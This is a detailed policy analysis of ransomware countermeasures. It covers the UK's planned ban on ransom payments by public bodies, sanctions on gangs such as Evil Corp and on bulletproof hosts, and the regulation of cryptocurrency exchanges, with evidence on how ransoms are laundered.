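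On 3 December 2026 the government confirmed that it would ban ransom payments by hospitals, schools, councils and infrastructure operators (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban would also apply when criminals only steal data, and that organisations that break it could face fines. The government plans to give more detail in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December and to legislate through a National Security Bill. None of the requirements is in force yet.

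The rules for everyone else became weaker. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) noted that neither the announcement nor the accompanying statement to Parliament mentioned the payment prevention regime. The table compares the government's consultation proposals with what it announced. Details of the statement come from CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*.

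| | Consultation, January 2025 | Announcement, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and critical infrastructure | May not pay | May not pay |
| Other victims who want to pay | Tell the government first; officials can block the payment | Tell the government within 24 hours after paying |
| Who must report attacks | Options ranged from some sectors to the whole economy | Medium and large organisations |
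| Deadline for reporting an attack | Options included 72 hours | Within 72 hours of discovery, with a second report after 28 days |

Officials can't stop a payment that is reported only after it is made. In its 2025 assessment, the Home Office judged that even a duty to report payments in advance would not, by itself, substantively change the status quo. Advance notice would at least have let officials block payments that are already illegal because the recipient is under sanctions.

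Later reports can still help the police and show how much victims pay. Australia already requires victims to report ransom payments. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Extortion and Ransomware (Reporting)*, an MP describes the Australian regime as successful so far and proposes that British companies with a turnover above £25 million report attacks within 72 hours. The Home Office was less positive in January 2025, when it wrote that reporting schemes in Australia, the United States and elsewhere had had "varying successes". A reporting law can also succeed in producing reports without reducing attacks.

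Reports could supply the baseline the Home Office lacked, but only if the reporting duty begins well before the ban. If both begin on the same day, nobody will know how often, before the law changed, gangs attacked the covered organisations or those organisations paid.

### Hidden payments and ruined victims

A ban might lead victims to pay in secret. Daniel and colleagues warn that a ban without exceptions could hide payments from investigators, and some respondents to the British consultation worried that companies headquartered abroad would pay through a foreign entity. Liska told The Record that a school might have an incident-response firm pay the ransom and bill the school for a monthly fee. The gang would then have proof of an illegal payment and could demand more money to keep quiet about it.

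The Home Office replies that most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to handle an illegal ransom. This is plausible, since the negotiators and trading desks that handle large ransoms have a lot to lose. Public bodies also have auditors, and managers who paid would risk punishment to solve their employer's problem. A private infrastructure company that faces ruin and has a parent company abroad would be harder to stop from paying.

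Refusing to pay can be very expensive. Skertic cites Baltimore, which refused a demand of around $76,000 and spent an estimated $18.2 million on recovery, and Atlanta, which refused $51,000 and spent around $17 million. These comparisons exaggerate the cost of refusing, because a city that pays still has to clean and repair its systems. The town of Colonie, New York, refused a $400,000 demand and restored its 500 computers in about two weeks. It had spent around $50,000 on a secure backup system three years earlier.

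Small firms are less likely to have such reserves. Even a large firm may not survive an attack. KNP, a British logistics group, blamed ransomware for its insolvency in 2023, in which more than 700 people lost their jobs. A ban limited to public bodies and infrastructure avoids most of this harm because other companies can still pay, but it also means the gangs keep most of their income.

The ban doesn't prevent harm to people who depend on public services. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for London hospitals, led two hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. An attack on a supplier can therefore disrupt hospital care. Synnovis is a joint venture between the health service and a private company, and the consultation left open whether the ban should cover essential suppliers. Respondents were divided.

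Exceptions could protect patients, but Daniel and colleagues point out that attackers will prefer to attack organisations they know are exempt. A waiver that takes time to obtain is also of little use to a victim who wants to end the crisis quickly. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, has said there will be "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. North Carolina allows none, but Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consultancy there, predicted to GovTech that the state would break its own law as soon as an attack shut down an emergency call centre. Gangs might attack emergency services to test whether the state would pay.

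Brett Callow, then an analyst at Emsisoft, thought gangs would keep attacking states with bans because other states would copy the bans if the attacks stopped. But this gives the gangs a collective-action problem too. A gang that made unprofitable attacks would bear the losses itself but share the benefit of discouraging new bans with every other gang. Unless they cooperate unusually well, most should prefer to leave those attacks to others.

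### Opportunistic attackers

Many gangs send malicious emails in bulk or buy whatever network access is for sale, and only then find out who their victims are. John Stark, a security consultant who teaches law at Duke University, told GovTech that hackers may not know about individual states' laws.

The Home Office rates the risk of a ban pushing attacks onto the rest of the economy as low, because attacks are opportunistic. But a ban can deter attacks on hospitals only if gangs distinguish between victims. The more random attacks are, the less a ban will displace them and the less it will protect the organisations it covers.

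A gang that breaks into networks at random may still choose which victims to keep attacking. The Home Office says criminals consider whether a victim is likely to pay before they invest time in an attack. If so, a ban could persuade some gangs to abandon a council's network after entering it. But as the illustration showed, compliance has to be higher to deter a gang that has already spent money on getting in.

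The British government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but will not publish a full list, citing security. Martin reports that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. The secrecy matters little for schools and hospitals, whose status is obvious, but it could matter a great deal for a software supplier or a data-centre company. If the ban covered such a company, it could truthfully tell attackers that it isn't allowed to pay, but a company outside the ban could make the same claim, so attackers have little reason to believe either.

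Britain's size also limits what the ban can achieve. RUSI, a London defence think tank, held a workshop on the plan in early 2025 for 38 participants, mostly senior industry figures. Zorz reports that some of them pointed out that Britain probably has only a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. If it has 5%, and the ban covers a fifth of those, it covers 1% of victims worldwide. At 90% compliance, the average attack in the illustration would bring in $138,740 instead of $140,000. That loss is too small to put a gang out of business, so the ban has to work by making the organisations it covers recognisably unprofitable to attack.

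### Extortion over stolen data

A ban may be easiest to justify when criminals have stolen data without locking any systems, because the victim can keep operating and would be paying only for a promise not to release the data. The Home Office reports a consensus in industry that the government should reduce payments of this kind.

But a ban can't remove all the profit from data theft, because criminals can also sell stolen data or use it for fraud. In the illustration, a covered victim brings in $14,000 on average, which is less than the $20,000 an attack costs. If the gang can sell the data for another $8,000, the attack becomes profitable again even though 90% of victims obey the ban.

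Publication also hurts people who had no say in the decision. In 2024 a gang posted three terabytes of patient data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish health board. Under a ban, a health board could not legally pay a gang to withhold such data. Supporters of a ban can reply that paying does not reliably prevent publication, and that health boards known never to pay should attract fewer thefts. The strength of the second point depends on how well a ban deters attacks, which North Carolina's figures were too few to show.

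### The Ransomware Task Force's roadmap

Daniel and colleagues accept that a ban could eventually reduce crime, but in April 2024 they thought that imposing one then would probably increase the harm, because most organisations were still unprepared to resist an attack or recover from one. Their roadmap, which gives the views of the Task Force's co-chairs, not the whole group, lists 16 milestones for governments to pursue first. They expected that even a government moving aggressively would need several years before it could consider a ban.

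The milestones fall into four groups. Governments would prepare potential victims by setting a national standard for ransomware defence, helping to pay for it, and requiring basic security from infrastructure operators and local governments. They would deter criminals by forming international police partnerships and coordinating their own agencies. They would disrupt the gangs by enforcing existing law on cryptocurrency exchanges and repeatedly attacking criminal infrastructure. Finally, they would support victims through a response fund, require reports of attacks, and make organisations weigh costs and benefits before paying a ransom.

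If more organisations can restore their own systems before a ban takes effect, fewer will need to pay, which would make the ban less painful and easier to enforce. There would also be fewer payments left for it to prevent. The co-chairs present the milestones as steps that could reduce the need for a ban as well as prepare for one.

They also suggest a government could begin with public bodies and extend the ban to private companies later. They see no evidence that this first step would reduce attacks, but think it might be justified for other reasons, such as keeping taxpayers' money from criminals and encouraging public bodies to prepare for attacks.

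The British plan follows part of this advice. It starts with public bodies and infrastructure and adds a duty to report attacks, but it omits the official check before payment. The support announced with it is also a poor match for the ban. Liska had criticised the American state bans as "all stick and no carrot" because legislators forbade payments without giving public bodies the money to defend themselves. The British government has budgeted £154 million for cyber defence more generally, but the £90 million it presents as support for the ban is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which will still be free to pay.

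## Sanctioning ransomware criminals and their suppliers

Unlike Britain's planned ban, which depends on who the victim is, sanctions depend on who receives the money. A company that is free to pay most gangs can therefore still break the law by paying a sanctioned one. Governments also sanction businesses that rent servers to gangs, although victims never deal with those businesses directly.

### How a designation works

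In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the sanctions list. When it adds someone, anyone in the country who holds that person's property must freeze and report it, and Americans anywhere are forbidden to deal with that person, directly or indirectly. OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) applies these rules to ransoms. They forbid victims to pay a listed criminal, and they forbid insurers, banks and negotiators to help. A foreign company can also break the rules by causing an American one to break them, for example by paying through an American broker.

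Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a payer who did not know, and had no reason to know, that the money would reach someone on the sanctions list. A victim can apply for a licence to pay, but OFAC's default is to refuse.

The British rules are similar. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the UK Treasury, can fine a payer up to £1 million or half the value of the payment, whichever is greater. It has applied strict liability since June 2022. OFSI's *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* (2024) states that it is unlikely to grant licences for ransom payments. Serious cases can be prosecuted, with prison terms of up to seven years.

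Because ransomware gangs share their income, sanctioning one member can make payments to others unlawful. Suppose a victim pays $1 million to a gang that gives 80% to the affiliate and 20% to the operator. If only the operator is sanctioned, the payment is still unlawful because $200,000 goes to a sanctioned person. The same applies to payments that any other affiliate collects through that operator. Sanctioning one leader can therefore make a whole group "unpayable", as MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin put it in *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*. Sanctioning an affiliate has much less effect because it covers only that affiliate's attacks, and victims usually can't tell which attacks those are.

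MacColl and colleagues reported on an online workshop that RUSI held in February 2025. The 35 participants, who spoke anonymously, came from Britain, the United States and Canada and included negotiators, payment brokers, cryptocurrency tracers, lawyers, police and officials. Some said that governments sanction people instead of ransomware strains because sanctioning a strain would leave its victims with no lawful way to pay. Former American officials gave a more practical reason at another RUSI meeting that September. They said that groups dissolve or change their names, but a person can be followed from one group to the next.

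### Four aims that pull against each other

British officials at the workshop said their main aim was to change what criminals expect to gain and risk. A designation removes a criminal's anonymity and may discourage him from travelling abroad to spend his profits. Designations are more important for naming culprits in Britain than in the United States, because British prosecutors rarely charge foreign hackers they have little chance of bringing to court.

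Officials also hope to spread distrust. An affiliate may leave an operator whose name has become a liability, and criminals may wonder why the police listed them but left out a partner. The Record's *British authorities have never detected a breach of ransomware sanctions* reports that police sometimes leave a name off deliberately, because the suspect is cooperating or because they want him to feel safe enough to travel to a country where they can arrest him. The list therefore omits some known criminals.

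The other two aims are to reduce payments and to encourage victims to report attacks. Both OFAC and OFSI treat a prompt report as a strong reason for leniency, which encourages reporting but weakens the threat of punishment for paying. OFSI says in its guidance that an investigation by the National Crime Agency (NCA), Britain's counterpart to the FBI, is very unlikely if the victim has come forward and cooperated. A desperate company may reasonably conclude that it should pay, report the payment and expect a letter at worst. Officials at the workshop seemed willing to accept some of this because they didn't want to punish victims for trying to survive an attack.

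### Checking a payment

The firm that sends the cryptocurrency usually does the sanctions check. It knows the gang's brand name, but the sanctions list contains the names of people, and gangs hide who their members are. So the firm looks for indirect evidence. It compares the wallet address, internet addresses and chat accounts with those from earlier attacks, examines the malware's code, and looks for familiar phrases in the ransom note and negotiation. If enough of this resembles the work of a listed criminal, the firm refuses to pay.

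Nobody has defined how much checking is enough, and OFSI doesn't prescribe any particular check. Participants said they had asked both OFSI and OFAC for clearer guidance without success, and one described the decision as "rolling the dice".

Even a fairly good check would make many mistakes. In an invented example, 50 out of 1,000 proposed payments would reach a listed person, and a check catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 135 payments, 95 of them false alarms, and clear ten payments to listed criminals. A firm that always followed the check would turn away 95 victims who could lawfully have paid and would still break the law ten times.

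Victims can also look for a second opinion. One participant had refused a payment as too risky, but the client found another firm that completed it. The participant believed that part of the money went to a sanctioned party. Another said that victims could "shop around for lower standards". With the check in the example, a victim of a listed criminal has a 20% chance of approval from one firm. If firms made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of three would approve the payment would be 49%. Real firms' mistakes overlap because they look at much the same evidence, but firms also differ in how much risk they accept, and the victim needs approval from only one.

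No one knows how often this happens. The client who changed firms is a single case, reported by the firm that lost the business. One participant pointed out that careful firms were more likely to attend a workshop on sanctions, so the market as a whole may be laxer than the discussion suggested. Some intermediaries reportedly already hide ransoms in their bills, which Liska thought schools might ask them to do under a ban.

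Still, participants thought the checks changed what victims did. Waiting for the result gives a victim time to calm down and consider other options. One participant said sanctions had made victims "think twice", and another approved of making them "jump through some hoops". These observations are plausible and come from people who see many negotiations, but nobody at the workshop gave a figure for how many victims reconsidered and did not pay.

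### Evil Corp

Evil Corp provides the longest record of what happens after a designation. The Russian group used malware called Dridex to steal more than $100 million, mainly through bank fraud. On 5 December 2019 OFAC listed the group and its leader, Maksim Yakubets. American prosecutors charged two members at the same time, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Yakubets's capture or conviction, as FinCEN noted. OFAC acted over Dridex, but Evil Corp was already moving into ransomware. The designation affected that business in a way it would not have affected bank fraud, because ransomware depends on the victim agreeing to pay.

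In May 2020 Evil Corp replaced BitPaymer, the ransomware strain it had used since 2017, with WastedLocker. In October 2020 OFAC published the first version of its ransomware advisory, which warned victims and those helping them about paying sanctioned criminals. WastedLocker then disappeared, and several closely related strains followed in quick succession, according to *To HADES and Back* (2022) by the security company Mandiant. Mandiant took this as a sign that the criminals were having trouble getting paid once researchers had publicly linked a strain to Evil Corp. The timing fits that explanation, because the group abandoned WastedLocker after a warning addressed to payers, which came ten months after the designation.

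Next, some members stopped relying on their own ransomware. Mandiant found that a cluster of hackers with strong links to Evil Corp had begun using LockBit, whose many affiliates made it hard to tell who was behind any one attack. They probably switched to evade sanctions, though Mandiant noted that renting ransomware also saved them the expense of constantly rewriting their own. LockBit's administrator denied the connection. In 2024, after police obtained LockBit's internal data, the NCA identified Yakubets' deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, as a LockBit affiliate. He had created more than 60 versions of LockBit to use in attacks and demanded at least $100 million from victims, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*.

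It's harder to say how all this affected the group's income. The National Crime Agency (NCA) concluded in *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) that the 2019 action had damaged the group's brand, made ransoms harder to obtain and driven many members underground. One of its directors added that "the harms attributed to the group have reduced significantly". But harm attributed to Evil Corp would have fallen anyway once its members attacked under other names. The NCA also found that the group had moved from mass attacks to fewer, richer targets, which could have made up for some of the lost payments.

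Participants at the RUSI workshop were divided too. One argued that the key members of Evil Corp had never regained their influence among criminals, but the report calls it unclear whether joining other groups' schemes dramatically affected their ability to make money. The published figures are too incomplete to resolve the question. Ryzhenkov demanded $100 million, but nobody has published how much he received. The NCA estimates that Evil Corp extorted at least $300 million in total, but gives no separate figures for the years before and after 2019.

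Evil Corp had protection that an ordinary gang might lack. Yakubets' father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, had been a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. After the sanctions, he arranged security for leading members and made sure that the Russian authorities left them alone. The designation couldn't get anyone arrested in Moscow, though it could make the group's victims afraid to pay.

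The displacement may also have hurt victims. Workshop participants thought sanctions had helped to break up the large ransomware brands into smaller groups and lone operators. A big brand has some incentive to supply a working decryption tool after payment, because future victims will hear about it. An unknown criminal has less reputation to protect, and participants said such attackers were less reliable and often more aggressive. Negotiators also have no record of how these attackers behaved in earlier cases.

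### Hosting companies

More recent designations target suppliers, including "bulletproof" hosting companies, which resist the police and ignore complaints about crime that would lead ordinary hosts to close an account. One such company may serve dozens of criminal businesses, so sanctions on it can affect many unidentified criminals.

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that ransomware criminals used. In July 2025 OFAC sanctioned Aeza Group, a host based in St Petersburg. Aeza's customers had included the BianLian ransomware gang, several sellers of password-stealing malware and a Russian drug market, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. OFAC also sanctioned a British front company that leased internet addresses to criminals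 for Aeza. According to Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026), the European Union sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land, along with its owner and a sister company, in July 2026 as part of its first joint cyber package with Britain.

These sanctions work through the legitimate companies that sell the host some of the network connections, internet addresses and equipment it needs. Those companies may not care about complaints of abuse, but they have to obey sanctions. The negotiator's check is of little use here, because ransomware victims pay the gang, not the host. Participants at RUSI's September 2025 meeting thought that suppliers like the host were more vulnerable than government hackers, who may have no foreign assets and no plans to travel.

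A host can respond by changing its name. American rules partly address this by automatically covering any company in which listed people together own at least half. Three of Aeza's leaders each own 33% of it, or 99% between them, so a new company with the same owners would fall under sanctions from its first day. But its name would not be on the list, so a supplier would have to find out who the owners were.

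False identities make that harder. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* describes First VPN, a service that hid the location of ransomware gangs and other criminals. OFAC designated it in July 2026. Its administrator had used invented names to rent equipment from companies that might have refused him because of earlier complaints. Making refusal a legal duty doesn't help a supplier that already wanted to avoid him but failed to recognise him.

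The spam studies found that servers were among the easiest things for sellers to replace, which is another reason for caution. Bulletproof hosting is scarcer than ordinary hosting, though, so gangs may need longer to replace it. The Treasury's announcements don't give the number of customers who left Aeza or First VPN, or how long they were offline. Without those figures, it's impossible to tell a serious disruption from a brief inconvenience.

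### Penalties, or the lack of them

Britain appears to have gone years without penalising anyone for breaching ransomware sanctions. OFSI told The Record, in response to a freedom of information request, that it had received no reports of payments to anyone on the British cyber list. When RUSI published its workshop report in April 2025, there had still been no known fine or public censure, even though alleged breaches had become public.

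The first sign of enforcement came in February 2026. OFSI disclosed that it was investigating between one and five suspected breaches of the cyber sanctions, all connected with financial services firms, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OFSI investigates first cyber sanctions breaches after five years of dormancy* (2026). It had not yet issued a warning or a fine in any of them. It would not give details, so the cases may not involve ransoms. By comparison, OFSI had recorded 394 suspected breaches of all kinds of sanctions in the previous year, 329 of them involving Russia.

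OFSI does use its powers elsewhere. In March 2026 it fined a technology company over two payments under another sanctions regime. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) cites the case as an example of strict liability. The company avoided a fine for earlier payments to the same recipient only because it had made them before the rule changed in June 2022.

The American record is harder to interpret, because OFAC can close a case privately. In its 2021 advisory, OFAC said it would be more likely to do so if the victim had taken security seriously, reported the attack quickly and cooperated. So the lack of a known fine by April 2025 doesn't prove that OFAC had ignored every sanctions breach. But other firms can't learn from private letters which checks OFAC considers adequate. In July 2026, OFAC repeated that it may impose penalties under strict liability.

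A rule that is hardly ever enforced probably shouldn't deter a victim who coldly weighs the costs. If a payment to a listed criminal has a 1% chance of leading to a £1 million fine, the expected fine is £10,000, which is trivial next to the cost of an idle factory. A payment firm is more exposed because it makes such decisions all year. If it made 100 such payments, it would have a 63% chance of at least one fine, and it might also lose its bank or its permission to operate. Fear of enforcement therefore matters most among intermediaries, and Mandiant found that at least some negotiators refused to deal with listed groups.

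The rule therefore depends on how strict the whole market is. Each time a careful firm refuses and a lax one takes the fee, the careful firm loses business. If regulators never punish anyone, more firms may become lax. But one workshop participant noticed that "fear of OFAC" grew after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when Western governments were imposing sanctions of every kind. That increase didn't require a fine over a ransom, so such fear may last for some time without a ransomware case, though it could fade along with the events that caused it.

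### Late designations and overlapping measures

Governments rarely use sanctions alone, which makes their separate effect almost impossible to measure. The US announced criminal charges and a reward on the day OFAC sanctioned Evil Corp. European police took down First VPN two months before it was sanctioned, and police seized LockBit's servers before the group's leader was sanctioned. Anyone deciding which measures to copy needs to know what each one achieves, though participants in the RUSI workshop suggested that separating the effects may not matter, since governments intend the measures to reinforce one another.

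Designations also tend to come late. OFAC listed Evgeniy Bogachev, who developed the Cryptolocker ransomware, in December 2016, more than two years after police had broken up his network. Britain's first ransomware designations, in February 2023, named seven people linked to Trickbot and Conti, which the National Crime Agency estimates had extorted at least £27 million from 149 British victims. Conti had shut down the year before. Sanctions can't prevent payments to a group that no longer exists, and its later inactivity isn't evidence that they worked. Late sanctions can still affect new groups that its members join, provided that someone recognises them there.

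One way to isolate the effect of sanctions is to compare countries. After the United States and Britain sanctioned LockBit's leader in May 2024, companies in both countries risked penalties if they paid the group. If LockBit's affiliates had expected less money from those companies, they would probably have attacked fewer of them. Sophos found that the two countries' share of victims on LockBit's leak site stayed fairly steady. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect, because the NCA believes that much of the site's data from this period was false, and the number of attacks doesn't show how many victims paid.

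Better evidence would come from comparing payment records before and after a designation, in countries that had imposed it and countries that hadn't. The European Union could have supplied the comparison, because it had listed only 17 people and four organisations under its cyber sanctions by the time of RUSI's September 2025 meeting. But a European company with an American insurer or broker would have been affected by the American rules too. The comparison is also becoming harder, since the EU's July 2026 package included people linked to Trickbot and Conti.

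## Exchange regulation and the laundering of ransoms

Sanctions on a gang work only if someone recognises its members. Rules for cryptocurrency exchanges partly avoid this problem, because an exchange has to check all its customers. The rules apply at cash-out, when criminals turn a ransom into money they can spend.

Cash-out looked like the best chokepoint in the chain. FinCEN counted 3,489 reported ransom payments in bitcoin from 2022 to 2024, worth about $2.0 billion. It counted 55 payments worth $25.8 million in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides addresses and amounts. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so investigators can follow nearly all of this money. Koven (2022) of Chainalysis argued to a US Senate committee that linking one wallet to a criminal immediately reveals which exchanges and mixers the wallet has dealt with, while a tip about a bank account only starts a long investigation.

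Gangs also have to move most of the money off the ledger at some point. They can pay some suppliers in cryptocurrency, but Chainalysis traced only about $14 million to sellers of network access in 2025, according to The Record. That is less than 2% of the ransoms it traced that year. *Tracing Money Laundering Across DeFi, Bridges, and Mixers on Ethereum* (2026) notes that launderers often cash out through centralised exchanges, which are run by companies that hold customers' funds.

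The ledger shows wallets but not their owners' names. An exchange can supply those names. The FBI identified the operator of Incognito Market, an online drug market, by tracing the market's cryptocurrency to an exchange account in his name, according to Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

### What exchanges have to do

Know-your-customer checks, the model for those proposed for cloud companies, start when someone opens an account at an exchange. The exchange asks for a name, address, date of birth and identity document, and checks the person against sanctions lists. It then monitors the account, using tracing software to estimate how much of each deposit came from wallets linked to crime. Staff can hold a suspicious deposit and ask the customer to explain it. If they still suspect a crime, they must report it to the authorities without telling the customer.

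In the United States these reports go to FinCEN, which received 7,395 about ransomware incidents that took place from 2022 to 2024, compared with 3,075 in the previous nine years. The increase may reflect better reporting as well as more attacks. Banks and other financial firms file these reports, as do exchanges. The reports help investigators but don't usually stop the ransom. Only 176 of the 7,395 concerned victims who had not paid.

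The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its rules to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019. Its "travel rule" requires these businesses to send the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer. If Anna sends bitcoin from her exchange to Ben's account at another, her exchange must pass on both names and account numbers, plus identifying details such as her address, so that both exchanges can check both people. Countries may apply lighter requirements to transfers below $1,000 or €1,000, and the American threshold is $3,000.

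The European Union has been stricter since the end of 2024. Its travel rule covers transfers of any size between cryptocurrency businesses. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet he says is his, the exchange must verify that he controls it. These businesses also need a licence, and those already operating had until July 2026 at the latest to get one. From July 2027 the EU will ban anonymous accounts and stop exchanges from handling coins designed to hide transactions.

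Even a strict travel rule has a gap where ransomware gangs collect their money. FinCEN found that the gangs overwhelmingly use unhosted wallets, which no business runs, so no business can supply the recipient's name. When the coins later move from such a wallet to an exchange, there is no sending exchange to supply the sender's name either. The EU's ownership check helps connect a customer with a wallet, but a criminal may well be able to prove that he controls a wallet full of ransom money, so the exchange still has to work out where the coins came from.

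### Exchanges and countries that don't enforce the rules

*Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, calls implementation of the FATF standards "voluntary and uneven" and identifies weak oversight in parts of Central Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Even inside the EU, only some countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, have much expertise in investigating cryptocurrency crime. In July 2026, Poland's government and president were still arguing over the national law needed to supervise the crypto market. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority will not be fully operational until 2028.

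An exchange also has a commercial reason to ignore the rules, because strict checks cost money and drive some customers away. In an early case, FinCEN penalised BTC-e in 2017. The largest case was against Binance, the world's biggest exchange, which pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking American anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. American authorities said it had failed to report over 100,000 suspicious transactions, some involving ransomware. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

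A second large exchange, KuCoin, pleaded guilty in January 2025 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The US Justice Department had alleged in the indictment that KuCoin prevented American customers from identifying themselves as American and lied to an investor by claiming to have no American customers.

These cases show that a government can reach a foreign exchange that wants American customers or banking, but not that the exchange's criminal customers lost access to their money. Binance pleaded guilty after growing for years with inadequate checks, and PISM reports that French prosecutors opened another investigation of it in 2025, over possible sanctions evasion by Russian users.

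### Where the ransoms went

In *A Tale of Two Markets*, Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022) traced 13,497 payments, worth $101 million in total, made to 87 ransomware operations. They took the payment addresses from Ransomwhere, a public collection to which anyone can submit evidence of a ransom demand. They then used a tracing company's labels to identify where the money first went after leaving the address the victim had paid.

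The researchers found two ransomware markets. Operators of mass-market, or "commodity", ransomware infected many devices and demanded a small, fixed sum from each victim. They often used one address for hundreds of payments, 697 in the most extreme case, and withdrew the money in many transfers. They had no clear laundering strategy and often used exchanges. Ransomware-as-a-service gangs usually gave each victim a new address, emptied it within minutes or hours, and relied mainly on mixers and "fraudulent" exchanges.

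Chokepoints were therefore easier to identify for mass-market ransomware, whose operators used businesses that keep customer records. But the 71 mass-market operations had received only $5.5 million between them, while the 16 ransomware-as-a-service operations had received $95.7 million, or 94% of the total.

"Fraudulent" here means that the exchange was on the American sanctions list. OFAC first listed an exchange in September 2021, a few months before the data end, so most of this money probably arrived before the exchanges were sanctioned. The finding therefore doesn't show that gangs ignored sanctions. Oosthoek and colleagues also traced the money only to its first destination, which they could identify for only part of it. Coins that went into a mixer may have reached an ordinary exchange later.

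Cable and colleagues studied a larger collection of 1,013 addresses that had received $917 million. Mixers, the most obvious way to hide the money, were the most common illicit destination. But even professional gangs often didn't use them, and only 42% of the addresses had sent anything to one.

The same research shows that ransoms are much easier to monitor on their way to the criminals than on their way out. Four sources supplied 96% of the payments to 292 ransomware-as-a-service addresses from Ransomwhere: the suspected negotiator's wallets (41%) and the exchanges Gemini (22%), Binance (18%) and Coinbase (15%). Victims and their negotiators have reason to use large, reputable businesses, while criminals can look for a business that asks fewer questions when they move the money on.

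Later figures for the cash-out side come mainly from Chainalysis. The 2019 figures in the table are as FXStreet (2019) reported them.

| Data | What the percentages count | Exchanges | Mixers | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, published 2019 | Ransom proceeds | 64% | 12% | 9% unspent |
| Cable and colleagues, mostly before 2023 | Addresses that sent anything there | – | 42% | 94% sent something to a high-risk or illicit destination |
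| Chainalysis, 2020–2024 | Ransom proceeds | 37% on average | Usually 10–15% in a quarter, until 2024 | – |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | Ransom proceeds | 39% | Substantially lower | More in bridges and personal wallets |

The fall in the exchanges' share from 64% to 37% may not show that regulation worked, because the 2019 figure may rest on different methods and a much smaller set of identified wallets. Within the later series, the share hardly changed. Centralised exchanges received about $317 million in ransom money in 2024, or 39% of the $814 million that Chainalysis had then traced for that year. Exchanges may have frozen some of this money, and some may have led police to a suspect, but criminals could plainly still cash out through them.

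Gangs did change the rest of the route, moving from mixers to bridges, which transfer value from one blockchain to another. According to TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*, bridge-related activity from ransomware wallets grew 66% in 2025, while mixer-related activity fell 37%. TRM, which sells tracing tools, argues that the shift made the criminals easier to follow, because they reuse the same wallets and recombine the money at the same cash-out points. PISM is less optimistic, noting that bridges often have no operator that a government can sanction or require to check customers.

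Gangs also left more money unspent in 2024. Chainalysis attributes this to fear of the police and uncertainty about which services were still safe. But the price of bitcoin more than doubled that year, so gangs had a good reason to wait even if they didn't fear arrest. If fear was the cause, regulation delayed some cash-outs, but the gangs still had the coins.

### From SUEX to Grinex

OFAC first sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange, SUEX, in September 2021. SUEX was registered in the Czech Republic but served customers from offices in Russia. The US Treasury said SUEX had handled money from at least eight kinds of ransomware and that over 40% of its known transactions involved illicit actors. SUEX held accounts at larger exchanges and traded through them for its own customers, so a large exchange could verify SUEX as a customer without knowing whose coins it was accepting. The sanctions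 gave those exchanges a legal reason to close the accounts.

Garantex, which operated mainly from Moscow, was harder to shut down. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three more years. The EU didn't sanction it until February 2025, the first time it had sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *EU sanctions Russian crypto exchange Garantex* (2025). In March 2025, American and European authorities seized Garantex's servers and froze more than $26 million.

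Garantex then moved its operations to Grinex, a new exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, according to the US Treasury (ICIJ, 2025). In August 2025 OFAC sanctioned Grinex and renewed its sanctions on Garantex. OFAC said Garantex had processed more than $100 million in illicit transactions since 2019, including ransomware payments (FinanceFeeds, *US Sanctions Russian Crypto Exchange Garantex Again, Targets Its Successor Grinex*).

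Ransoms were a small part of this business. Grinex handled nearly $100 billion in trades of A7A5, a digital token tied to the rouble, in 2025, according to DL News' *How crypto exchange Grinex shuttering poses ‘serious damage’*. That is more than 100 times the ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide that year, although the same tokens can change hands many times. Russian companies needed the exchange to pay foreign suppliers, and A7A5's backers included a Russian state bank. An exchange that has so many other customers and a government that wants it to survive doesn't need ransomware gangs as customers, but it also has little reason to refuse them.

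Grinex shut down in April 2026 after what it described as a hack by foreign intelligence services. The shutdown may have done more damage than the sanctions, but in July PISM still described a network of exchanges and brokers in Kyrgyzstan, Georgia and the United Arab Emirates that converted roubles into cryptocurrency and back. Britain had sanctioned several more of them in May, and the EU had banned dealings with all Russian and Belarusian cryptocurrency providers.

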